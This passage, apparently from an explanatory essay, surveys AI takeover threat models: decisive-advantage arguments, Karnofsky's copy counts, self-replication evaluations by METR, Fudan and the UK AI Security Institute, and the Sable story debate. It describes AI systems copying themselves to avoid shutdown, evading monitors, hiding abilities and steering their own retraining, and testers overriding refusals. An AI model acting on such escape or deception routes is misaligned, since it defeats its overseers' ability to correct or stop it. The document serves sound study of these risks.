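But the other AIs would also help the escaped AI in some ways. They would produce more research for it to absorb, and one more AI buying and selling services would attract less attention. The AIs that people used for protection would also have to be trustworthy. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano's picture assumes everyone has an aligned version of the most powerful AI that anyone can build. In the five-step scenario nobody has an aligned AGI yet, so people would have to defend themselves with weaker systems that they could trust or stronger ones that they couldn't.

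### How a small lead might become dominance

Even in a slow takeoff, some team is ahead of the others. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw a 30% or greater chance that a single project or AI would be able to take over the world. His main worry was an unaligned AI inside the leading project.

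The argument starts from military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and Kokotajlo thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of 30 years before. If progress becomes ten times faster, 30 years' worth takes three years, and if it becomes a hundred times faster, it takes less than four months. A lead of that length should therefore be enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

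Kokotajlo argued that a project could get so far ahead without making more discoveries than the rest of the world put together. In his simple model, each project publishes some discoveries and keeps others private, and it can use its own private discoveries plus everything that anyone has published. The project with the most private discoveries therefore has the most to work with, even though the others jointly discover far more. If it also adds private discoveries slightly faster than the others do, its lead grows. Hanson had expected leaks to keep such leads small. Kokotajlo replied that leaks do not speed up just because research does. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, and still needed another four years to build its own.

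The historical step has weaknesses. Kokotajlo imagined the Germany of 1939 arriving in 1910 and overwhelming everyone, but critics pointed out that its army would have lost the foreign trade that supplied it and might soon have run out of fuel. The figure of 30 years also comes from great powers, which were already a sizeable fraction of the world. A project that spends a billion dollars a year is about one hundred-thousandth of the world economy and would have to double about 17 times to match it. Defenders of the argument cite Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico with a tiny force and ruled it within about three years, though he had tens of thousands of local allies.

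Kokotajlo later concluded that his argument contained a serious mistake. The argument assumes that a lead measured in years stays the same length when everyone speeds up. Suppose the closest rival needs a year to reach the leading team's present level. If both teams start working ten times as fast, the rival will get there in about five weeks. The argument requires a lead of three years at the new speed, so the leader would need discoveries that would have taken its rival thirty years at the old speed.

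The post also contains an arithmetic slip. In its sketch of a takeoff, the leader is six months ahead at a crucial stage, which Kokotajlo equates with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. Ten to a hundred times six months is 5 to 50 years, so only the upper part of the range reaches the 30 years his historical claim requires.

The model of public and private discoveries still holds after the correction, as does a narrower form of the point about leaks. In his Forethought essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asked whether a country that led in AI could pull ahead of all the others economically. A commenter on the essay refers to Kokotajlo's post and argues that ideas would still spread at the ordinary human pace even if one country were progressing a hundred times faster than normal.

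If secrets take a year to leak, a rival that relies on leaks is normally one year of progress behind. When the leader moves a hundred times as fast, the same delay leaves the rival a hundred years of progress behind. But a rival with fast AI researchers of its own can make the discoveries itself instead of waiting for leaks.

Davidson's essay also considers growth that keeps getting faster, in which an initial economic lead widens over time, as it did for the larger of the two AI empires in the 2010 argument. RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for the point at which an early lead in AGI becomes permanent. The leader earns more from its AI, reinvests the money and moves further ahead, until neither better policy nor ordinary competition can help the others catch up.

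Many of these arguments favour the laboratory that an AI escapes from more than the AI itself. The AI leaves with only the abilities it had at that date, while its developer keeps making discoveries and has far more computers. Like anyone else outside, the AI would have to wait for new secrets to leak, unless it could steal them faster than human spies do. It would also need an income. Critics of Kokotajlo's argument said that companies sell their technology because the income pays for more research, so a team that hoards its technology will fall behind in a booming economy. An AI could partly avoid this problem by selling finished work while keeping its methods secret, much as a search company sells advertising without revealing how it ranks results.

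Other teams could also unite against a hoarder and stop publishing what it needs. Kokotajlo thought such a coalition would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a small number of talented people talking to one another. But he had a leading company or government in mind, and competitors who would never unite against one of their own might well do so against an escaped AI. If they stopped publishing, they would also learn less from one another.

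### Pooling several teams' secrets

An AI that only reads published research cannot overtake teams that also have secrets, but it might if it obtained the secrets of several teams at once. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose five teams share 10 published improvements and each keeps another 4 private. Each improvement lets an AI do 10% more with the same computing power, and the gains multiply, so a team with 14 improvements reaches 1.1¹⁴, or about 3.8, times the original level.

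| Who holds the improvements | Number | Level reached | Compared with one team |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI with only the published ones | 10 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| One team | 14 | 3.8 | 1 |
| An AI with one team's full set and a quarter of the other four teams' secrets | 18 | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| An AI with everything | 30 | 17.4 | 4.6 |

The AI that has every team's secrets is 4.6 times as capable as any of the teams, even though it has discovered nothing itself. Most of that advantage disappears if secrets are hard to transfer. If the AI can use only 4 of the other four teams' 16 secrets, perhaps because the rest work only with a different design of model, it is about 1.5 times as capable as a single team.

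Even the larger figure depends on generous assumptions. Teams working on the same problem often make the same discovery. If all the teams have two of their four secrets in common, there are only 12 different secrets instead of 20, and the AI's advantage falls to about 2.1 times. If the gains add up instead of multiplying, an AI with every secret is about 1.7 times as capable as one team. The example also compares the AI and a team at equal computing power, so a team with five times as many computers as the AI would more than make up for a 4.6-fold disadvantage.

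The advantage is also a one-time gain. Once the AI has every improvement, it gains nothing more until somebody makes a new discovery. If it kept its access to all five teams, each new batch of secrets would widen the gap, but the pace would depend on how quickly the teams made discoveries. In foom, the AI's growing ability would speed up the discoveries. The pooled secrets could start that process only if the AI used its 4.6-fold advantage to do its own research and that research quickly produced further improvements.

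### Winning by number

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argued that even AIs only about as capable as people could defeat humanity, because there could be so many of them. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level AI will already have enough computers to run a vast number of copies.

Karnofsky based his estimate on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and supposed that such an AI arrives around 2036. Training it takes 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or a little over 300 million years, which is equivalent to running several hundred million copies for a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, more than a hundred times the American armed forces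 including reserves, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the computers they had.

The estimate depends heavily on how much computing power each copy needs. Karnofsky's figure is about a tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report. Using that central estimate and changing nothing else gives around 30 million copies. Techniques that let a model compute for longer before it answers would reduce the number further, because each copy would use more computing power. However, Karnofsky expected a later arrival date to make the number larger.

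It matters more for the five-step scenario that these copies run on the developer's computers. An AI that escaped and obtained one ten-thousandth of that computing power could run about 30,000 copies, roughly the workforce of a large company. They could do a great deal of damage and earn money to expand, but they would not come close to rivalling the human population. Copies of one model also share its weaknesses, so a defense that worked against one might well work against the others. In 2022 nobody could test how much research such a group could do without human help.

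Karnofsky agreed that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching computers off, but he expected a large population of AIs to find some way to protect itself, for instance with the help of human allies. He gave a similar answer to the objection that AIs have no bodies. They could pay or persuade people to act for them, and might already be operating robots and military equipment. He thought that if hundreds of millions of skilled people on another planet were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet, their physical absence would not be very reassuring.

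Others expect people to see warning signs and intervene in time. Karnofsky thought there would probably be signs, but that people might not be able to act on them. Civil wars and revolutions also have warning signs, and fighting then breaks out quickly once enough people believe they can win together. This comparison supports Karnofsky only if the AIs can recognise their opportunity before people remove most of them, and isolated early attempts would make that removal more likely.

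The most relevant objection to Karnofsky's conclusion is that if many companies and governments have AIs, each might keep the others in check. He replied that this would not help if the AIs had different goals from people and were willing to cooperate against them. But he had assumed such cooperation at the outset and explicitly left the reasons for it to later essays. Cooperation is easier to believe of copies of one model than of different companies' AIs, which might have incompatible goals. If a large share of the AIs stayed loyal to people, their numbers would strengthen the human side.

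Karnofsky also thought that a world in which people deliberately ran very few AGIs could be more dangerous than one with many. He quoted the researcher Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Plenty of computers would be able to run an AGI, but almost none would be doing so, and a single escaped AI could multiply with little competition. In Christiano's world, an escaped AI would have to compete for computers with many AIs almost as capable as itself, unless they took its side, as Karnofsky feared.

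## 2023 to mid-2025: self-replication becomes something evaluators measure

Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies and Yudkowsky's AGI that took over computers across the internet were thought experiments. In 2023 researchers began testing language models, which are neural networks trained on text, on some of the tasks that such an AI would have to do. They asked the models to open accounts, rent servers and install other models on them, and recorded how far each one got.

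### METR's tests of 2023

An early set of tests came from METR, a non-profit group then known as ARC Evals. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for what they wanted to measure. An AI has this capability to the extent that it can do four things without human help:

- earn money, legally or otherwise
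- turn money into computing power
- install itself on new systems and make itself better
- notice that a plan is failing and try a different one

Kinniment and colleagues did not require the AI to escape from its developer, so that their measure would still apply if somebody leaked or stole the weights. Their definition includes self-improvement, which makes it broader than self-replication.

METR turned each model into an agent by connecting it to a program that ran the commands the model wrote and showed it the results. Three of the four agents used versions of GPT-4, and the fourth used Anthropic's Claude. Each agent attempted 12 tasks. One of the easiest was to find a password stored on a computer, and one of the hardest was to trick a student, who had agreed to take part, into giving up a university login.

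Nine of the 48 attempts succeeded, all on four simple tasks such as looking up a figure on Wikipedia. No agent managed to install a language model on a rented server, though one got partway. The agents got stuck in loops, invented results and lost track of passwords, and some ended their own process by mistake. One that was supposed to deceive the student researched a different person with the same name.

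METR deliberately chose tasks that were easier than surviving alone in the real world. An AI that could survive alone should manage most of the 12, so an agent that failed nearly all of them was clearly far from being able to. Success would have been much weaker evidence that an agent could survive alone, because METR supplied the necessary accounts for most tasks and tested each ability separately. The tests also measured only ability, not willingness. When a model refused to do something unethical, a person changed the refusal to an agreement and let the model continue. This happened ten times in one attempt at the student task.

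Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their agents were far from capable of autonomous replication and adaptation, but that their tests gave little assurance about the next generation of models. More training or a better program around the model might remove weaknesses such as the loops.

One of the hardest tasks resembled the fourth step of the five-step scenario, in which the AI improves by using others' discoveries. The agent had to download a small Meta model and train it further to handle longer texts. All four agents failed, two of them while still trying to set up a server. Later replication tests focused on copying and on obtaining resources.

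### Copying a whole system

In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two AI systems had gone much further and successfully copied themselves (Pan, Dai and colleagues, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, 2024). The systems used open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba that were weaker than the leading models of the time. The "red line" in the title refers to public statements, including one by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other computer scientists, that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

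In March 2025, a larger study by Pan, Dai and colleagues, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested 32 models, nearly all of them open-weight. The Fudan team wanted copies that could keep running after the original was shut down. If an AI system relies on a model that runs on a company's servers, its copy does too, and stops working when the company switches the model off.

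Each system received login details for a second machine and an instruction to replicate itself there, with no explanation of how to do it. Smaller models had 40 minutes and larger ones two hours. An attempt counted as a success if the copy was running on the second machine at the end and answered a greeting.

Eleven of the 32 systems replicated at least once in ten attempts, according to the paper's main results, although its discussion gives the number as nine. Two of the best succeeded seven times out of ten. A model with about 14 billion weights, small enough for a mid-range personal computer, succeeded three times. Models that scored higher on a general test of ability tended to replicate more often (a correlation of about 0.69).

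Critics replied that ordinary computer viruses have copied themselves for decades without threatening humanity. A virus stops spreading once people fix the weakness it exploits, and it does not gain new abilities as it spreads. The AI systems also had login details, and their own files included ready-made programs for starting them up. The critics therefore considered the team's test a fairly easy programming exercise and saw no clear connection between passing it and self-improvement.

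The Fudan team's further experiments partly address the point about fragility. The researchers made the second machine less suitable, for instance by removing software the copy needed or leaving too little disk space. One system solved every problem, in one case by deleting files already on the machine. A traditional virus cannot solve a problem its author did not foresee. But these were small obstacles on machines the researchers controlled, and nobody was trying to stop the copying.

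In another experiment, the same system read a notice that a new version would replace it and that the old one would be shut down permanently. The researchers asked it to keep the system running during the upgrade, and it copied itself to another machine. Pan and colleagues describe this as escape without explicit instructions. They had not mentioned copying, but it is a fairly obvious way to keep a system running, so the experiment is weak evidence that an AI would copy itself to pursue its own goals.

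OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already tested stronger models on related tasks and found that they failed most of them. Pan and colleagues think those tests underestimated what the models could do. That may partly explain the different results, since the program around a model can greatly affect what it achieves. But the tasks also differed. One of OpenAI's required the model to write a server that identified its users through the Bitcoin network, which is probably harder than using login details it has been given.

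The Fudan experiments covered only part of the scenario's second step. The systems started on a machine that already held their weights, while a company's closed model would first have to get its weights out of the company's computers. In Palisade's 2026 experiments, the models had to break into the machines they copied themselves to.

### The steps before and after copying

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench tests all four parts of replication, from obtaining resources to keeping a copy running. In some tasks, a model has to buy computing power from a cloud company or pass the identity checks that financial services use.

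The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives scores for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power but had more trouble setting up a copy and keeping it running.

That last result seems to conflict with the Fudan studies, in which even small models set up copies of themselves. Different test conditions may explain this. The Fudan systems had access to a machine with suitable hardware and could look through their own files to see how they worked. RepliBench's copying tasks may have been harder, but the institute does not disclose the details of its high-risk tests, so outsiders cannot easily compare the two.

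An average success rate of 60% across separate tasks also overstates the chance of completing all of them in a row. An AI with a 60% chance at each of four stages would complete the whole sequence about 13% of the time. It could try again after a failure, but every attempt would give people another chance to notice it. The UK AI Security Institute made a similar point about sequences and added that the tasks are simplified versions of real ones. It thought the models of 2025 were unlikely to succeed outside controlled conditions.

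The institute also reported no evidence that models were trying to replicate spontaneously. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Palisade's paper on its experiments, mentions that leading agents had already tried to copy themselves or get their weights out in controlled evaluations. Both statements can be true, because an evaluator may give a model a goal, or threaten it with shutdown, to see what it will do.

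RepliBench does not cover self-improvement, which the institute tests separately. An AI could therefore pass every task and still be no more capable a year after its escape than when it escaped. A separate dispute arose in 2026 over whether such copies could keep up with the laboratories.

### From a single copy to a large population

In November 2024, METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which considers the consequences of the individual skills. In a passage that Pan and colleagues quote, it argues that an unaligned AI can do only limited damage if people can easily catch it and shut it down. An AI that can replicate outside human control may be able to avoid shutdown, which would remove this limit.

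METR later defined an AI capable of rogue replication as one that can acquire the resources it needs to operate independently of people, maintain those resources, and avoid losing them to a shutdown. The number of copies depends on all three abilities. Kinniment and colleagues asked in 2023 what "thousands or millions of copies" might do if they ran for years, but a single copy could take a very long time to become a million.

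Suppose each copy earns 10% more a month than its computers cost, and the copies spend the surplus on making more copies. Their number then doubles about every seven months, and one copy becomes a million in about 12 years. If each copy earns twice what its computers cost, the number doubles every month and reaches a million in 20 months. These figures are invented, and earnings would probably fall as more copies competed for the same work. In the slower case, people could stop the growth by finding and shutting down 10% of the copies each month.

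That may be difficult. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes an optimistic case in which a rogue AI has spread to only a few data centres, which the authorities find and switch off. In a more pessimistic case, many copies run on personal computers, and tracking them down could be "effectively impossible". The paper suggests cutting off the AI's income and supplies by making cloud companies, financial services and online job sites check that their customers are real people. RepliBench's tasks include such identity checks, so evaluators can at least measure how well the checks work against AI.

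*The Closing Window* (2026) is also pessimistic. It notes that the leading models are fairly small, and considers it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous one could run on a group of computers that no authority monitors. It cites a RAND report on extreme countermeasures, including electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground and an attempt to shut down the global internet. Both would greatly harm people, so a government might well tolerate a small population of rogue AIs instead.

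An AI trying to stay hidden could run on home computers if it were small enough, but in the Fudan tests smaller models were usually worse even at copying themselves. A larger model would need more powerful hardware, and the companies that rent it out want payment and can inspect their customers. Copies that are impossible to find may therefore be too weak or too few to do much, at least until small models become more capable.

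METR came to regard rogue replication as one of two main developments that could lead to an AI takeover. The other, a faster route close to foom, is AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast or otherwise sets off a rapid takeoff. In its late-2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR considers the risk of takeover likely to be low if AI can do neither, though it allows that there may be other routes.

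For that report METR used a general measure rather than testing replication step by step. The measure is the length of software task that an agent completes half of the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached about 2 hours 42 minutes, and a deliberately aggressive projection gave 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought that an AI would need more than this to keep its money and computers while police and fraud investigators looked for it, and judged rogue replication very unlikely over that period. Agents also did worse in untidy situations than in tests. Some that could solve hour-long coding problems made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, and part of METR's reasoning relied on the company's assurances.

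This conclusion applied only to the following six months. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a survey from August 2025, estimates that the threshold for autonomous replication is the ability to complete tasks that take a person weeks, whereas GPT-5 managed tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes. Palisade's paper says the length of tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would reach two 40-hour weeks after about 20 months, in spring 2027. With the seven-month doubling time that METR found over a longer period, it would take three years. The threshold itself is uncertain, because nobody knows how well an AI's skill at software tasks predicts its ability to survive while people are trying to stop it.

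### What the companies did about it

The large AI companies began testing for replication at about the same time as METR. Google DeepMind calls the danger "self-proliferation", a loop in which an AI earns money, buys resources, copies itself and improves itself. In 2024, its Gemini 1.0 model could do few of the relevant tasks. Anthropic adapted METR's idea and paid more attention to hacking and deception. Its Claude 3 models partly succeeded at some tasks, but not reliably.

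OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, in late 2023. It ranked a model's autonomy on a scale from low to critical. In the wording that Pan and colleagues quote, a model was critical if it could survive at a profit and replicate in the outside world with minimal instruction, get its own weights past existing security, or do AI research with no human help. OpenAI therefore gave replication the same weight as the ability to do AI research alone, which might lead to rapid self-improvement.

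In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* put AI self-improvement and self-replication in separate categories. Self-improvement is one of the framework's three "tracked" areas of capability, along with cybersecurity and biological and chemical capabilities. Autonomous replication and adaptation is in a second group, for capabilities that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. According to The Decoder, the danger must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its effects immediate or irreversible. OpenAI was still working on threat models and tests for the second group, which suggests that it did not yet have a convincing account of how replication would lead to harm, or a good enough way to measure it.

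Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that past versions also listed autonomous replication as a capability that the company would track and that required safeguards.

One reasonable argument against tracking replication separately is that copying adds no new abilities. A rogue population would have to do its damage through other skills, such as hacking or biology, and a company that watches for those skills should notice a dangerous model anyway. But critics of OpenAI's decision objected to a policy that guards only against harms somebody can describe in advance. A very large population might also do serious harm with ordinary skills. Kinniment and colleagues gave the examples of blackmail and paying people to commit crimes. A model could be good enough at such things to be dangerous in large numbers,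 yet fall below every threshold for hacking or biology.

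## 2025: whether the case for AI danger depends on foom

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work, would wipe out humanity whoever built it, and that governments should stop anyone from trying. Yudkowsky had defended foom since 2008, and reviewers soon disagreed about whether the book's argument still relied on such rapid self-improvement.

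### How Sable gains power

The middle of the book is a story about Sable, an AI owned by a company called Galvanic. Sable performs better the more machines it runs on at once. One night Galvanic runs it on hard mathematics for sixteen hours, using 200,000 GPUs, the processors that run large AI models. If each of Sable's thoughts during the run were worth one English word, a person would need more than 14,000 years to think them all. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a guide to a video version of the story, reproduces the main passages about that night.

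Galvanic has trained Sable not to try to escape, and its safeguards worked on earlier models. But during the night Sable begins to think in concepts that the monitoring does not recognise, and an alarm that should go off stays silent. Sable knows Galvanic will train it on its answers the next day, so it repeats the thoughts it wants later versions to have. It also decides not to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous unsolved problem, because a proof would attract attention.

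Scott Alexander summarises the rest in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. Galvanic releases a smaller version to the public. Some copies contact one another, get the weights out and pay for computers with stolen cryptocurrency. A large unmonitored copy then directs the others. They recruit people, set up factories and laboratories, hinder rival companies and make sure Galvanic's next models suit Sable. Later Sable spreads a disease that causes cancer, and people give it enormous computing power to look for cures. It becomes superintelligent only near the end, and humanity then dies out.

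So Sable changes itself somewhat on the first night and a great deal at the end, but in between it mainly gains machines, money and influence. It holds back because it cannot be sure that a much smarter version would keep its goals. On the book's website, in *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they kept Sable fairly close to human level to show that an AI need not become superintelligent quickly to be extremely dangerous. They consider this an especially slow scenario. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* they add that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and that Sable might then have reached superintelligence easily.

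For most of the story, then, one of the four marks of foom is missing, because recursive self-improvement doesn't cause Sable's rise. The story follows the five-step scenario closely except at the fourth step, where Sable holds its rivals back and steers its developer's research from inside instead of gathering other teams' discoveries. This gives it more influence than reading published papers would, but only as long as it keeps its secret access to Galvanic.

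### Is a sudden jump still necessary?

In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier complained that the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in its introduction and never explains why anyone should expect it. An earlier version of the review used the word "foom" and called it "load-bearing for everything that follows". Collier reasoned that the book gives people only one chance to align a superintelligence, which makes sense only if present AIs are too different from it for people to learn anything from them. But AI had been improving fairly predictably. Yudkowsky once expected AIs to go almost immediately from the level of a village idiot to Einstein's, but they had already spent years somewhere in between.

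Max Harms, an alignment researcher and novelist, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the book's case for AI danger does not depend on foom. The book's main claims are that people can in principle build an AI cleverer than themselves, that nobody knows how to give such an AI the right goals because training produces systems their makers do not understand, and that nearly any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power. Harms argued that these claims would be equally true whether the AI took a week or twenty years to develop.

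Harms thinks people get only one chance even if progress is slow, though this claim looks more dependent on speed. If astronomers discover an asteroid too late to make more than one attempt to deflect it, their earlier experience with spacecraft helps but doesn't give them a second attempt. Harms also thinks that several AIs could take off in parallel, and that steady progress need not be slow. AI 2027, a widely read scenario from earlier that year, arrived at an intelligence explosion by extending existing trends.

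In a comment on this reply, Collier agreed that the original wording had been too extreme, but she still thought the book's story needs "a pretty radical discontinuity between the first AGI and previous systems". This is a weaker condition than foom, because an AI could differ sharply from its predecessors if its makers found a better training method, even if it had not improved itself at all. Collier's evidence was that Sable acquires both the desire and the ability to escape in a single night, and that the book treats everything people learned from earlier models as useless against it.

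Some commenters denied that Sable is such a break. Earlier AIs in the story had already thought about avoiding retraining. Sable's leap comes from three technical advances, which one commenter considered about as many as separate one generation of OpenAI's models from the next. Collier had also wrongly credited Sable with introducing its non-human language of thought, which was the work of Galvanic's engineers. Another commenter pointed out that this correction changes little, because Sable still develops new concepts overnight that make it more capable and defeat the monitoring.

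Alexander also found the jump too convenient. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares had invented a technology that exactly accounts for their disagreement with people who expect many competing AIs to improve gradually. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this on their website, in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*. Their best guess is that a gap like the one between chimpanzees and people separates today's AIs from dangerous ones, but they think their argument would hold without such a gap.

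AI in Context retold the story in a video with less of a jump. In that version, the AI reasons in ordinary words, runs as many separate copies and retrains its own weights. A story cannot prove that a takeover would work, but comparing the versions makes it easier to see that the jump explains why Galvanic's safeguards fail on a particular night and why nobody notices. An unaligned AI could get out in less dramatic ways. In a passage that Harms quotes from the book, cautious officials hold the AI back until foreign spies steal a copy and more reckless people run it. Once the weights are outside, the later steps are the same.

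A middle position is that the AI improves gradually but its dangerous abilities appear fairly suddenly. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* argues that AIs can go quickly from managing a task occasionally to managing it reliably. If an escape plan has 20 steps and an AI gets each one right 90% of the time, it succeeds in about 12% of its attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in about 82%. A laboratory that tested the steps separately would see scores rise by a tenth while the chance of a successful escape rose almost sevenfold. The danger would be sudden, but the system would be of a familiar kind, so most of what people had learned about it should still apply.

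Collier's objection is strongest against the book's certainty. She would have accepted a book claiming that superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, but the title presents that outcome as certain. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* similarly criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for shifting between a claim about techniques like today's and a claim about any techniques at all. One defender of the book, answering Collier, conceded that it does not establish certain death. People might know much more about alignment by the time they can build a superintelligence. So AI danger does not depend on foom, though the book's certainty may well require some kind of jump.

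### One chance or many

The jump matters because gradual progress is supposed to give people more chances to correct mistakes. In a slow takeoff, several AIs have similar abilities at any time, and each is only slightly better than the one before, so safeguards that worked on the last model should mostly work on the next. If they fail and an AI escapes, it is probably too weak to take over. People can stop it with the help of the other AIs, find out what went wrong and fix the fault in later models. On this view, the first unaligned AGI is one of a series of failures, and people stay in control through all of them.

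Some people responsible for alignment at the companies already think in these terms. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, on improving safeguards "incrementally with our models". Collier adds that no particular level of intelligence guarantees world domination, because the outcome also depends on how people and other AIs respond. Biologists she spoke to doubted that an AI could do the kind of bioengineering described in the book without many slow real-world experiments. There may therefore be a wide range of ability in which AIs outperform human experts but cannot defeat humanity alone.

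Defenders of the book answer that failures in that range only prepare people for an easier problem. A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* says that people can observe and learn from the earlier failures, but that a later one "kills the observer". Reaching that point gradually does not make the failure any easier to survive. Harms adds that an AI too weak to take over may not even think about trying, because the thought would be of no use to it. Its good behaviour would then be poor evidence of how a stronger AI would behave.

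*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* illustrates this with a spacecraft and a war. NASA's Viking 1 lander could receive new software by radio, so its engineers had a way to correct mistakes after it reached Mars. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery, but it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. The German invasion of France in 1940 was continuous, with battalions crossing the border one after another, but France could not rebuild its fortifications between battalions.

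These cases show that gradual events can be irreversible, but not that AI development will be. The critical review that the commenter was replying to points out that the book dwells on disasters and leaves out the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that returned safely. The comparison holds only if something prevents people from correcting a mistaken AI, as distance prevented them from fixing the lander.

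The second step of the five-step scenario does this, because the developer can no longer correct every copy. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that it is "too late" once a superhumanly smart AI with alien preferences has escaped. Their claim is weaker for an AGI at roughly human level. People may be unable to correct that AI after it escapes, but they can still try to align the next one.

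Having many chances to align AGI also helps less if nobody can reverse an escape. Suppose companies build ten generations of AGI, and each has a 10% chance of an unaligned escape. If people can clean up after an escape, they should expect to do so about once. If they cannot, there is a 65% chance that at least one unaligned AGI remains permanently at large. If people learn enough to halve the risk with each generation, that chance falls to about 19%.

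Collier agrees with the book on the first step, that an AGI could be unaligned. She doubts that safeguards must fail at the second step, or that an AI that got past them would necessarily win. The made-up figures support her to the extent that people learn from one generation to the next. But they also show that slow progress is not enough to protect people, because each new generation is another chance to permanently lose control of an AI.

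### Why an unaligned AGI might come first

The fifth step adds that the unaligned AGI is established before anyone has an aligned one. A simple reason to expect this order is that an aligned AGI must have the right goals in addition to being an AGI. Unless people solve alignment by the time they can build an AGI, the first one will be unaligned. One commenter in the Collier exchange thought that alignment research was on course to fall behind, but took seriously the possibility that alignment would be profitable. An AI that reliably does what its users want is more useful, so companies might develop alignment methods simply to sell a better product.

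How much the order matters depends on what the unaligned AGI can do before the aligned one arrives. It may be unable to improve itself safely in that time. Sable delays becoming superintelligent because it has its own alignment problem, and if nobody else has solved alignment, an escaped AGI probably hasn't either. If it was cautious about its goals, it might not attempt foom.

That would give people time, but it also makes it hard to decide whether to publish alignment research. A method for making an AI keep human goals might work equally well for other goals. If an escaped AGI was holding back from building successors only because it did not trust them to keep its goals, published research could give it the method it needed. But keeping the research secret would slow down everyone else who was trying to build an aligned AGI.

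Competition between companies might make an aligned AGI arrive sooner without preventing an unaligned one from escaping. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two rivals are each only a month behind the leading American company. One rival uses the other's research to help align its own AI. But the leader's unaligned model, Agent-4, escapes to China, where it cooperates with a Chinese AI.

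### Foom from a different kind of AI

Most of this discussion assumes that AGI will develop from today's language models. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, does not expect it to, and argued in 2025 that foom was therefore still likely.

The main evidence is the human brain. Byrnes thinks that its outer layer, the cortex, uses more or less one general learning method. The genome that specifies the brain is rather small, and evolution had little time to change the design after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with that design invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that researchers could discover a comparably simple and powerful method for machines. It might need only about as much hardware as one gaming computer, even for training.

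An AI that learned in this way would not need its makers to gather examples and arrange training for each new job. People can learn to run a restaurant by running one, and Byrnes expects such an AI to learn similarly but much faster. The step from a laboratory curiosity to an AI better than experts in many fields could then be very short, and a small team might take it while everyone was watching the large companies.

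Byrnes concedes that very profitable inventions seldom go undiscovered for years after they become possible, although wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin are arguably exceptions. Critics replied, much as Christiano had to Yudkowsky, that useful but incomplete versions of the new method should come first. They also pointed out that several alternatives to the usual language model design perform about as well, which suggests that scale matters more than design. But all these designs might share a limitation that a really different method would not have.

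Another part of the argument now looks weak. Byrnes thought language models owe most of their ability to imitating human writing, and so would struggle to go far beyond what people already know. But developers can also train them on problems whose answers a computer can check, and by late 2026 AI had solved famous mathematical problems that no person had. AGI is therefore less likely to require a new method. A much more efficient method could still exist, and looking for one is fairly cheap. One critic estimated that a training run with about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost roughly $200,000.

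Byrnes disagrees with the five-step scenario at the fourth step, because an AGI of this kind would soon have little to learn from other teams. The second and third steps would be easy for it, even if it learned much more slowly than Byrnes expects, since an AI that fits on a gaming computer has millions of places to run. Modest hardware needs could therefore make an escaped AGI almost impossible to remove, with or without foom.

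### Escaped AIs alongside the laboratories

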